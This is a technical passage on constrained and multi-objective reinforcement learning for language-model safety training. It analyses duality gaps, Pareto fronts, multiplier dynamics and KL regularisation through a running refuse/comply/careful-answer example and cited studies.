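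The steep drop in cost also illustrates Jiang and colleagues' point that evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced policies. A sweep can therefore skip a stretch of the front that a weight in between would have reached. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with separate scores for quality and factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about six times the smallest. Choosing the weights according to the measured shape of the front cut that ratio to about three.

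### Chebyshev scores and learning without weights

A different way of combining the scores can select policies in a dent. The Chebyshev score measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

max(a · (R_best − R), (1 − a) · (C − C_best)),

where a is between 0 and 1 and a lower score is better. In the three-policy example, the ideal point has reward 10 and cost 0. Refusal falls short by 10 on reward, compliance by 10 on cost, and the careful answer by 7.5 on reward and 3 on cost. With equal weights, the careful answer wins with 3.75 against 5 for each of the others. It wins for every a between 0.23 and 0.57. A straight line cannot reach into a dent, but the corner of a rectangle can, and policies with equal Chebyshev scores lie on the sides of such a corner.

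Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested whether this advantage holds when an algorithm has to learn the policies. In their first environment, a submarine looks for treasure, and more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The front is concave, meaning dented along its whole length, and contains ten known solutions. They ran Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, with 11 different weightings of the scores. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and keeps track of many undominated trade-offs.

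| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev score | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

With the linear score, the learner found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as expected from the straight-line argument. It did little better with the Chebyshev score. That score can in principle select a solution in a dent, but Q-learning is not guaranteed to find it, and the learner sometimes found solutions early and lost them later.

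Hypervolume, a common summary measure, is the area that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. The linear score found only two of the ten solutions but still reached 97 per cent of the true front's hypervolume. A high hypervolume is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the balanced policies.

The ranking changed in the second environment, where an agent collects three kinds of objects in four connected rooms and the true front is unknown. The linear score found more solutions than the Chebyshev score and had a higher hypervolume, 71 compared with 49. Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning there because it stores values for every combination of state and action, and the environment has too many. A language model has far more, so Pareto Q-learning in this form cannot be used for its safety training, even though it did best on the non-convex front.

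### Whether the helpful-harmless front is dented

The literature on language models mostly assumes that the front is concave in places. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies helpfulness and harmlessness directly, says only that concave fronts "may arise" in such tasks. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues more definitely that no single fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs, because the mapping from a language model's parameters to its scores is highly non-convex. But a non-convex mapping does not settle the shape of the front. The theory in *SURF* covers problems that are non-convex in the policy and still have a front that fixed weights can reach completely.

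Nor do the experiments by Lu and colleagues measure a dent. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and compared three fixed weightings with weights that change during training. These are the average results for one of the training algorithms:

| Weighting | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
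| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring efficiency | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The changing weights matched or beat every fixed weighting on all three measures. A dent in the frontier cannot explain this, because no policy dominates one that exactly maximises a fixed positive weighting. If these averages reflect the scores used in training, the fixed-weight runs had not reached the optimum for their weights. Changing the weights seems to have made training more efficient, which is useful but doesn't show that the optimal policies under the fixed weights were the wrong ones.

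A sweep of fixed weights cannot reveal a dent on its own, because exact training never returns a policy inside one. A dent would at most leave a gap in the results, and weights that are too far apart leave gaps too. The seven fixed weights in the Safe RLHF experiments have the same limitation. A better test would train some models with a fixed penalty and others with an explicit cost limit. It would be good evidence of a dent if a limit-trained model fell below the straight line between two well-optimised penalty-trained models and no other deterministic policy dominated it. Both conditions would need to be judged on the scores that training maximised.

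### Weights that change during training

When part of the Pareto front is concave, changing the weights during training can help if the changes depend on where the policy is. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) divide the space of possible losses into sectors and confine each training run to one of them. They show that this is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum whose weights adapt at every step. On a synthetic problem with a concave front, ten such runs produced solutions spread along the front, while 100 runs with random fixed weights did not. The adaptation works because each run has a target region, much as a cost limit gives the multiplier a target.

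Lu and colleagues adjust rewards in two other ways, neither of which sets such a target. The simpler method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor when a new version of the model extends the best front found so far. This can change how strongly the model learns at a given step, but not which policy has the highest weighted score, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order.

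The other method does change the balance. It raises an objective's weight when that objective's gradient is large or also points towards improvement on the other objectives. In the mathematics experiments, the model learned early to write shorter answers, so the weight on brevity quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The method also improved the trade-off between correct and secure code on SafeSQL, a test in which the model writes database queries that must resist attack.

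These gains came where the model could still improve on several objectives at once. When Lu and colleagues tried Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights brought only limited gains.

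## When the duality gap is zero and when it is not

Replacing a fixed weight with an adjustable multiplier λ does not by itself lead training to the careful answer, because the policy update at each value of λ is the same as under a penalty fixed at that value. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of the dual function g(λ) and the highest reward a deterministic policy can earn within the cost limit. With a cost limit of 3, always refusing has a Lagrangian of 3λ, the careful answer has 2.5 at every λ, and complying has 10 − 7λ. The dual function is the largest of the three. It falls until λ = 1, where refusing and complying tie at 3, and then rises, so its lowest value is 3. The best deterministic policy within the limit earns 2.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5. On a plot of reward against cost, this is how far the careful answer lies below the straight line between refusing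 and complying.

Allowing random mixtures of policies leaves the dual value at 3, because a mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its components' Lagrangians and can't exceed the largest of them. But the best feasible reward rises to 3, because complying 30 per cent of the time gives an average reward of 3 at an average cost of 3. The duality gap is then zero, though the policy that earns this higher reward is the mixture rather than the careful answer.

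Without mixtures, the size of the gap depends heavily on the limit. If the limit were 2.9, the careful answer would slightly exceed it, and refusal would be the only feasible choice. The dual value would be 2.9 and the best feasible reward 0, so this slightly stricter limit would make the gap almost six times as large.

### Why randomising closes the gap in general

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for every constrained reinforcement learning problem in which the scores are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). In safety training, a policy that always refuses will usually satisfy Slater's condition.

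Their proof looks at how the best reward changes with the limit. Let P(c) be the highest expected reward available at a cost limit of c, with mixtures allowed. If P is concave, meaning that its graph has no dents, the gap is zero. They take this step from a known theorem, but for a single limit the argument is short. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at the actual limit d and lies on or above it everywhere else:

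P(c) ≤ P(d) + λ · (c − d) for every c.

The slope λ is never negative, because loosening a limit can't lower the best reward. Any policy π earns at most P(C(π)), the best reward available at its own cost, so

R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d) ≤ P(d).

The left side is the Lagrangian, so g(λ) is at most P(d). But g is never below P(d), the best feasible reward, so g(λ) = P(d). Slater's condition ensures that the line isn't vertical, since a vertical line would require an infinite multiplier.

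With mixtures, the three-policy example has P(c) = c for limits from 0 to 10, and the line has a slope of 1. Without mixtures, P is a step function that jumps to 2.5 at a limit of 3 and to 10 at a limit of 10. No straight line touches this function at 3 and stays above it elsewhere.

It remains to show that P is concave. Paternain and colleagues do this by describing each policy by what it does and how often. The occupancy measure of a policy is

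ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where s is a state, a is an action, t counts the steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. For a language model that answers one prompt, ρ is simply the frequency of the prompt multiplied by the probability of the response. The expected discounted total of any score r is then

V = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a),

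with the sum running over states and actions. Reward and cost are both linear in ρ, even when they are complicated functions of the policy.

The proof also needs the set of occupancy measures to be convex, so that the average of any two is the occupancy measure of some policy. Paternain and colleagues take this fact from a 1988 paper by Borkar. The policy with occupancy measure ρ takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in s.

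Averaging the action probabilities can give a different result. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if it chooses "go" in two successive states, and any "stop" ends the task. One policy always goes and the other always stops. If we average their action probabilities, the new policy goes half the time in each state and succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If we average their occupancy measures, the new policy still goes half the time in the first state, but it always goes in the second, because only the policy that always goes ever reaches that state. It therefore succeeds 50 per cent of the time, halfway between the original policies' success rates of 0 and 100 per cent.

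Now take the best policies for two limits, c₁ and c₂, and average their occupancy measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. The resulting policy earns the weighted average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the weighted average of the two limits. Therefore

P(μc₁ + (1 − μ)c₂) ≥ μP(c₁) + (1 − μ)P(c₂),

which is the definition of concavity and completes the proof. In terms of ρ, the constrained problem is a linear programme, with a linear objective and linear limits.

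Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and explicit limits trace the same Pareto front. Their front includes mixtures, so the careful answer isn't on it. A weight of 1 leads to the point with reward 3 and cost 3, but other policies tie with it at that weight, so the weight alone doesn't identify the right policy.

### What a limited network can lose

The theorem covers all policies, including many that a given neural network can't represent. Paternain and colleagues call a network ε-universal if, for any policy, some setting of its parameters comes within ε of that policy in every state. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Writing P* for the best reward of any feasible policy and D*_θ for the dual value when only the network's policies are available, they state that

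P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B_r0 + ‖λ‖₁ · B_r) · ε/(1 − γ).

Here B_r0 is the largest possible size of the reward, B_r is the largest possible size of any score subject to a limit, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem.

The formula adds two losses in reward, one from tightening the cost limit and one from imperfect imitation. A network that imitates a policy imperfectly may exceed the cost limit, so we tighten the limit by B_r · ε/(1 − γ) and imitate the best policy for the stricter problem. Each unit of tightening lowers the best achievable reward by at most λ. Imperfect imitation can then lower the reward by up to B_r0 · ε/(1 − γ) more. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a small early error can lead the agent into different states later.

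The published formula holds if reward and cost are discounted averages per step. Paternain and colleagues state it for discounted totals, but their own lemma about occupancy measures gives a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) in that case.

Using averages, suppose each step has the scores of the three-policy example, so that both bounds are 10 and the multiplier is 1. Let ε be 0.01. For a single response, γ is effectively 0, the limit tightens from 3 to 2.9, and the loss is at most

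(10 + 1 × 10) × 0.01 = 0.2.

For a task of about ten steps, with γ = 0.9, the loss could reach 2 out of a best possible reward of 3. For about a hundred steps, with γ = 0.99, the tightened limit would be −7, which no policy can meet, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Actual losses may be far smaller than these worst cases, but the guarantee is much stronger for single replies than for long tasks.

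Choosing among only three deterministic policies is an extreme case of limited representation. An even mixture of the three is at distance 4/3 from the nearest of them, so ε is far too large for the theorem to apply. The gap of 0.5 therefore does not contradict the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes about training

A zero gap says nothing about whether training finds a good policy. When Paternain and colleagues turn to an algorithm, they add an assumption: for every λ, reinforcement learning returns a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the highest value the network can reach. Given this, they show that after at most

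(λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηa)

updates of a single multiplier, the dual function is at most ηB/2 + δ + a above P*. Here λ₀ and λ* are the starting and optimal multipliers, η is the step size, a is the chosen accuracy, and B bounds the square of the constraint violation. In the three-policy example with mixtures, λ* is 1 and the largest violation is 7, so B can be 49. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.01 and a = 0.1, the method needs at most 500 updates, and the remaining error is at most about 0.35 + δ.

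The claim that safety training stalls at a bad policy implies that δ is not small. Suppose training starts from a policy that always refuses and never leaves it. At λ = 0, refusal has a Lagrangian of 0 and compliance has 10, so δ is at least 10. Refusal is well within the cost limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the policy does not change. The model is useless, but the theorem still holds because it allows an error of 10.

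So the zero-gap theorem doesn't rule out stalling. Paternain and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that reinforcement learning algorithms perform well, which they attribute to getting close to the maximum. Yet they also warn that competing goals can interfere with each other and make training plateau. They raise this as an objection to fixed weights, but it should apply equally to policy updates made under a multiplier.

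The theory narrows down where a run can get stuck. For a fixed set of policies, g is the highest of a family of straight lines in λ, so it is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. This holds for any network, however limited. If each policy update were exact, the search for λ could not get stuck above the minimum of g.

Paternain and colleagues test both sources of error in a small gridworld, where an agent must cross from left to right over one of two bridges. The unsafe bridge is the shorter route, but the agent must avoid it with 99 per cent probability. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step outside the goal. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned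 to take the safe bridge.

They then made the policy coarser by grouping squares together and making the agent behave the same way throughout each group. The gap grew as the groups became larger, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful route. The experiment supports the bound's prediction about representation, but it is weaker evidence about training because a table of action probabilities for a small grid is much easier to optimise than a language model.

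### The theorem for language models

*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory to language models with a KL term. Its constraints require a minimum improvement over the reference model, such as a 5-point rise in the average safety score.

The problem has two versions. In the first, the developer chooses response probabilities directly. Expected scores are linear in those probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the problem is convex. The duality gap is then zero if some policy stays strictly within every limit. In the second, the developer chooses the network's weights, and the problem is no longer convex. The guarantee then holds only to the extent that the network can produce the probabilities in question.

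The KL term also removes ties, so for any λ exactly one choice of probabilities maximizes the Lagrangian. In the three-policy example with an even reference model and β = 0.1, the minimum of the dual function and the best feasible policy's score after the KL penalty are both about 2.95. The gap is therefore zero, even though that policy almost never gives the careful answer.

For the network version, Zhang and colleagues prove that

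0 ≤ gap ≤ (M + β + M · ‖λ‖₁) · ν,

where M is the largest size of the reward or of any constraint score. The parametrisation gap ν plays the role of ε. It covers errors in the response probabilities and also errors in the KL divergence from the reference model. As before, λ belongs to a slightly stricter problem. There is no factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the whole response counts as one action.

With M = 10, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the bound is 20.1ν, so ν must be below about 0.025 to guarantee a gap below 0.5. Learned scores can have a wider range. The safety scores that Zhang and colleagues plot span several tens of points. With M = 50, ν must be below about 0.005 for the same guarantee.

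### Whether real models meet the condition

Zhang and colleagues consider a small ν reasonable because large transformers, the type of network behind language models, can approximate a very wide class of functions, and because developers keep trained models close to the reference model. Neither reason gives a numerical value for ν.

The first reason concerns what some sufficiently large network can do, whereas ν describes a particular network. Their assumption is also very demanding, since the network must come within ν of every possible policy on every prompt. A counting argument shows that no real model can do this over all prompts. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters is stored in 112 billion bits, so its parameters have at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. There are 2ⁿ rules that assign "refuse" or "comply" to each of n prompts. Even among short messages, there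 are far more than 112 billion possible prompts, so some rules have no matching setting. For such a rule, the model under any setting gives the required response at most half the time on at least one prompt, so ν is at least 1.

Most of the rules that a model can't follow are senseless, such as refusing whenever a hash of the prompt is odd. The bound holds under a much weaker assumption than the one stated. The network only has to come close to one policy, the best one for the slightly stricter limit, on average across prompts.

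That seems plausible. To imitate the policy, the network has to anticipate how the reward and cost models would score its responses. In the single-limit experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the language model and both scoring models each have about seven billion parameters, so the scores should not be hopelessly complex for it to learn. But this does not establish the figure of 0.005.

Closeness to the reference model is of limited help. If the best policy barely differed from the reference model, the network could represent it well without changing at all. A standard inequality limits the total difference in probabilities to √(2K) when the KL divergence is K. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 this way would require K to be at most 0.00005, which would mean that training had changed almost nothing.

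Researchers could measure a relevant version of ν by comparing a trained model's probabilities with those given by the formula for the best policy. A close match would show that the network can represent that policy, but a poor match could result from either limited capacity or poor training. The main theorems of Zhang and colleagues don't help separate these causes because they assume that training finds the best weights for each multiplier. The researchers analyze approximate training separately.

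### Deterministic policies

Forbidding randomness is the clearest way to get a positive gap. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, point out that acting at random is often unacceptable where safety is critical. They also cite two older results for problems with finitely many states and actions: the best deterministic policy may earn less than the best random one, and finding it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. The proof by Paternain and colleagues fails for deterministic policies because averaging the occupancy measures of two of them usually gives the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises.

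Rozada and colleagues show that the gap is zero even for deterministic policies if two conditions hold. No single state can ever have a positive probability (non-atomicity), and some deterministic policy must meet the limit with some margin. Physical systems with continuous random disturbances typically satisfy the first condition. For example, a robot whose sensor reading varies continuously can take the risky action whenever the reading falls in the lowest 30 per cent of its distribution. Its average reward and cost are then the same as if it took the risky action at random 30 per cent of the time.

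A continuous range of actions does not guarantee a zero duality gap. In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, the developer can choose any point between full refusal and full compliance, but there is only one situation to respond to. At a harm limit of 0.5, the lowest feasible loss of helpfulness is 0.87 and the dual value is 0.5, so the gap is 0.37.

A language model is deterministic when its operator always selects the most probable next token. The exception does not strictly apply to such a model because prompts are discrete, but a large variety of prompts has nearly the same effect. Suppose ten equally common prompts all have the scores of the three-policy example. A deterministic model can comply with three and refuse seven, for an average reward of 3 and an average cost of 3, and the gap is zero. With seven such prompts, the best it can do is comply with two and refuse five, and the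 gap is about 0.14. With 101, it can comply with 30, answer one carefully and refuse 70, and the gap is 0.005.

Over a large set of prompts, forbidding randomness lowers average reward only slightly. If prompts differ, the multiplier can also direct compliance to the requests that gain the most reward per unit of harm. But a small duality gap does not assure a developer that each request will get a careful answer.

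### Agents that choose separately

A gap can also appear when several agents randomise but can't coordinate. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) studies teams in which each agent has its own policy and draws its actions independently, as drones sharing an area might.

The counterexample has two agents that each choose 0 or 1 at every step. If both choose 0, the team earns a reward of 1 and a point on one safety score. If both choose 1, it earns the same reward and a point on a second safety score. If they choose differently, it earns nothing. The discount factor is ½, so totals are twice the per-step averages. Each safety total must be at least ⅛.

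Let p and q be the probabilities that the two agents choose 0. The team's reward is

2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q),

and the two terms are also the two safety totals. The best feasible choice is p = q = ¼, or equally p = q = ¾, which earns 5/4. The dual value is 2, so the gap is ¾.

A shared coin flip would close the gap. If both agents chose 0 on heads and 1 on tails, they would always match, earn the full 2 and total 1 on each safety score. With separate fair coins, they match only half the time and earn 1. Independent agents can't coordinate to produce the average of "both choose 0" and "both choose 1", so their set of occupancy measures isn't convex.

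Primal-dual training fails badly on this example because the agents switch between both choosing 0 and both choosing 1, and each of those policies leaves one safety score at zero. Chen and colleagues also tried a method without multipliers, which improves a safety score if one is too low and otherwise improves the reward. It came close to the best feasible policy from suitable starting points. In a second example, primal-dual training found the best policy in one iteration, but the method without multipliers never reached a feasible policy from some starting points.

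Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, accept the gap and solve the dual problem because it is easier to divide among agents. They then analyse how far the result may be from feasible and optimal. This gap does not affect a single language model replying to a user, since one policy controls the whole response, but it could matter for several models trained as a team with shared safety limits.

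### Limits that must hold in an uncertain environment

Developers may want a policy to meet its safety limit even if the environment differs from the one used in training, so they judge reward and safety each by its worst environment in a specified range. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) explains why the usual proof of a zero duality gap then fails. The worst environment for reward may not be the worst for safety, so the Lagrangian no longer describes performance in any single environment, and one occupancy measure can't represent both scores.

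Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a counterexample with two states in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The agent earns reward in the first state and safety points in the second. One action keeps it in the first state, and the other moves it to the second with a probability between 25 and 75 per cent. From the second state it always returns to the first. The worst case for reward is a 75 per cent chance of moving, and the worst case for safety is 25 per cent.

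Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a required safety total of 1, with a discount factor of ½. That can't be the gap for a solvable problem, because no policy in the example can guarantee a safety total above 2/9. Their formulas give a much smaller positive gap at requirements that a policy can meet. If the required total is 2/17, the best policy chooses the risky action half the time and earns about 1.684, while the dual value is about 1.711. The gap is 0.027, and it stays below 0.03 at every feasible requirement. The example still supports the conclusion that robust problems can have a gap, but it is not evidence that the gap is large.

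According to Ma and colleagues, Zhengfei Zhang and others proved in 2024 that the duality gap is zero if the agent picks a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and keeps to it. In the two-state example, the agent would commit to the risky action in about 53 per cent of episodes and avoid it in the rest. This earns the full 1.711, slightly more than the agent would get by choosing at random at every step.

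The counterexample depends on actions that affect later states. If a language model gives one reply and only the mix of prompts is uncertain, the worst-case cost is the maximum of several linear functions of the response probabilities, so it is convex, and the worst-case reward is the minimum of several such functions, so it is concave. The problem over probabilities is therefore convex, and its duality gap is zero whenever some policy keeps the worst-case cost strictly below the limit. This argument does not cover a model that acts over many steps with tools or software that may behave differently after release.

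## Why the right multiplier can still give the wrong policy

A zero duality gap doesn't determine which policy training will return once λ reaches its optimal value. In the three-policy example, that value is 1, and refusing, complying and every random mixture of the two have a Lagrangian of 3. A policy that complies 80 per cent of the time therefore scores as well as one that complies 30 per cent of the time, even though the first has an average cost of 8, which exceeds the limit of 3.

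A short simulation shows what training does with this tie. Suppose that each policy update finds the policy with the highest Lagrangian, that λ starts at 0, and that the step size is 0.1. Compliance wins while λ is below 1, and each round of it adds 0.7 to λ. Refusal wins above 1, and each round of it subtracts 0.3. After the first update, λ runs through a cycle of ten values:

| λ | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
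|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | comply | refuse | refuse | comply | refuse | refuse | comply | refuse | refuse | tie |

If the model breaks the tie by refusing, λ returns to 0.7 and the cycle starts again. (If it complies, the values shift slightly but the proportions stay the same.) Over a full cycle the model complies in three rounds out of ten, so its average reward and average cost are both 3, which matches the theory. But no single checkpoint behaves like the average, because each one either complies with everything or refuses everything, and the careful answer never appears. A developer who stops at a random round and releases the latest model has a 30 per cent chance of releasing one that always complies.

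A smaller step doesn't help. With a step of 0.01, the policy still flips in the same proportions, even though λ stays between about 0.97 and 1.07 and looks as if it has converged.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general difficulty. When the gap is zero, the best feasible policy π* is always among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ*. The reason is short. Since π* meets the limit,

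R(π*) − λ* · (C(π*) − d) ≥ R(π*),

and with a zero gap R(π*) is already the highest value that the Lagrangian can take at λ*. But other policies may reach the same value, and some of them may break the limit or waste reward.

Their example is an agent that has to monitor two places. It moves between three states, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. The solution is to toss a fair coin in each state to choose between the two available moves, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each state.

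We can turn the requirements into weighted rewards, so that each step earns 1 in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. If λ₁ is above 1 and is the larger weight, the agent does best by staying in R₁ forever, and likewise for λ₂ and R₂. None of these policies meets both requirements. The only remaining candidate is λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but then every state earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Even with the right weights, finding a policy that meets both requirements is exactly as hard as the original problem.

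Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy without randomness, but a problem with constraints often requires randomness. Both can be true at the optimal multiplier only if several policies tie there.

### Running the multiplier after training

Their remedy is to give the policy the multiplier λ as an extra input and teach it the best behaviour for many values of λ, rather than look for a single policy. They then keep updating the multiplier while the trained policy runs. When the agent has spent too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises until the agent goes there and stays. Once it has spent more time there than required, λ₁ falls and the agent leaves. In effect, the multiplier gives the agent a memory of how far behind it is on each requirement.

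Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that behaviour generated this way meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its long-run expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B is the largest difference between a single-step score and its requirement. The proof assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for every multiplier. In the three-state problem, the trained agent switched between always leaving R₁ and always staying there, and spent a third of its time in R₁ on average. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

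The remedy is possible in principle but fits a deployed language model poorly. A developer could train a model that takes λ as an input, score each response with the cost model, and update λ between responses. In the three-policy example, this system would start at λ = 0 and comply with the first two dangerous requests it received. After that it would never refuse more than three in a row, so a user who was refused would only have to keep asking. Harmless requests would make this worse, because each answer with a cost of 0 lowers λ and so allows more harmful answers later. Because λ cannot fall below zero, the system in this example would give at most two harmful answers in a row, which may still be too many.

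The guarantee applies to totals over a long run. That works for an agent that must visit a place often enough, or for a service with a monthly budget for an expensive resource, but not for a limit meant to protect against individual harmful answers.

A simpler alternative is to average the policies from all rounds of training. In the simulation, that means storing the complying and refusing checkpoints and using the complying one for 30 per cent of requests. This gives the right averages, but the result is again the 70/30 mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that storing every checkpoint is impractical. A developer usually can't get the same mixture by averaging the checkpoints' parameters instead, because the theory averages the probabilities that policies assign to responses, and a network with averaged parameters may behave quite differently.

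### How the KL term breaks the tie

The picture changes when training includes the KL term, because only one set of response probabilities is then best at each λ. With an even reference model and β = 1, the optimal multiplier in the three-policy example is about 1.085, and the relative weights of the responses are

- refuse: e⁰ = 1
- comply: e^(10 − 10.85) ≈ 0.43
- careful answer: e^(2.5 − 3.255) ≈ 0.47.

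Dividing by their sum gives a policy that refuses 53 per cent of the time, complies 23 per cent and answers carefully 25 per cent (rounded). Its expected cost is 3, as required. No other policy ties with it.

The tie creates a kink in the dual function g, whose slope equals the limit minus the cost of the best policy. Without the KL term, two policies with different costs are tied for best at λ = 1, so the slope jumps there from −7 to 3. With the KL term, the slope changes gradually and passes through zero at one point, where the best policy's cost equals the limit, so the multiplier can settle. With a step of 0.1 and exact policy updates, λ goes from 0 to 0.70, 1.31, 1.10 and 1.08, then stays within 0.01 of its final value.

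But a unique answer isn't necessarily the one the developer wants. If the expected cost is exactly 3 and the model gives the careful answer with probability q, the remaining probability must split 70 to 30 between refusing and complying. Maximising the reward minus the KL penalty then gives

q = 1 / (1 + 1.84 · e^(0.5/β)).

The 0.5 in the exponent is how far the careful answer falls below the line between refusing and complying. The formula gives the careful answer a probability of 0.4 per cent at β = 0.1 and 25 per cent at β = 1, and no value of β raises it above about 35 per cent. The result also depends on the reference model. If that model already answers carefully 90 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between refusing and complying, the trained policy answers carefully 86 per cent of the time at β = 1, but only 6 per cent at β = 0.1. So a strong KL term can preserve careful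 answers the model has already learned, while a weak one lets training replace them with a mixture of refusing and complying.

### Finding the multiplier before training the model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this structure to avoid the back-and-forth between policy and multiplier. Because the best policy for each λ has a known formula, the dual function has one too. In the notation used here it is

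g(λ) = β · E_x [ ln E_y exp( (r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) − d)) / β ) ],

where the prompts x come from the dataset and the responses y from the reference model. A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model, score them, and find the lowest point of g by ordinary convex optimisation, without training anything. In the three-policy example with β = 1, the function is just

g(λ) = ln( (e^(3λ) + e^2.5 + e^(10 − 7λ)) / 3 ),

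and a pocket calculator is enough to find its minimum of about 2.80 at λ ≈ 1.085. The second stage trains the language model once, with that multiplier as a fixed penalty weight. To illustrate the shape of the function on real data, Huang and colleagues drew 128 responses from a model called Alpaca-7B and used 1,000 prompts. The same stored scores also serve for other limits and other values of β.

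They prove that the solution is unique as long as the safety scores vary among responses to the same prompt and no weighting of the constraints cancels that variation. If every response to a prompt had the same cost, changing λ would not change the policy. They also show that the curvature of g is the variance of the cost under the best policy, averaged over prompts, divided by β. This limits the multiplier's step size, because gradient descent settles near the minimum only if the step is below 2 divided by the curvature. In the example, the limit is about 0.13 with β = 1 but less than 0.01 with β = 0.1. A weak KL term therefore removes the tie in theory, but λ still swings back and forth unless the step is very small.

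One-shot dualization depends heavily on the samples. When β is small, a few high-scoring responses dominate the average of exponentials. If careful answers are so rare in the reference model that none appears among 128 samples, the estimate of λ does not reflect them.

The trained network may also fail to match the formula. To address this, Zhang and colleagues use CAID (Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization), which starts from the one-shot multiplier and then repeats two steps. It measures how much safer the current trained model is than the reference model and adjusts λ accordingly, then trains the model further with the new λ. Each adjustment is therefore based on the network's actual behavior. In their experiments on helpfulness and safety, each measurement used 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, and each round of training was one pass through the data. The resulting models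 met their safety targets more closely than one-shot models did.

The theory also shows why a small duality gap can hide a large error in the policy. As the previous section explained, the gap is at most proportional to ν, which measures how closely the network can imitate any policy, but the possible error in a safety score is proportional to the square root of ν. This is because the Lagrangian is almost flat near its peak, so a noticeable change in behaviour barely changes its value. For the three-policy example with β = 0.1 and ν = 0.001, the one-shot bound allows an error of about 0.02 in value but about 3.2 in the expected safety score, which is more than the limit itself. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but an almost exact value is not evidence that the model meets its limit.

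### Why the multiplier lags behind the policy

So far each policy update has been exact. In practice, training moves the policy a little at a time, and this creates another source of instability. Suppose that the model only refuses or complies, and complies with probability p. Its Lagrangian is then

L = 3 + (10p − 3) · (1 − λ).

Training raises p while the multiplier λ is below 1 and lowers p while λ is above 1. In turn, λ rises while p is above the limit of 0.3 and falls while p is below it. If both start low, the policy becomes more compliant, but λ begins to rise only after p passes 0.3. By the time λ reaches 1, p is far over the limit, so λ keeps rising and the policy swings towards refusal. The policy is still refusing nearly everything when λ falls back below 1.

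*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in robotics, where the multiplier always reacts late, so training alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious.

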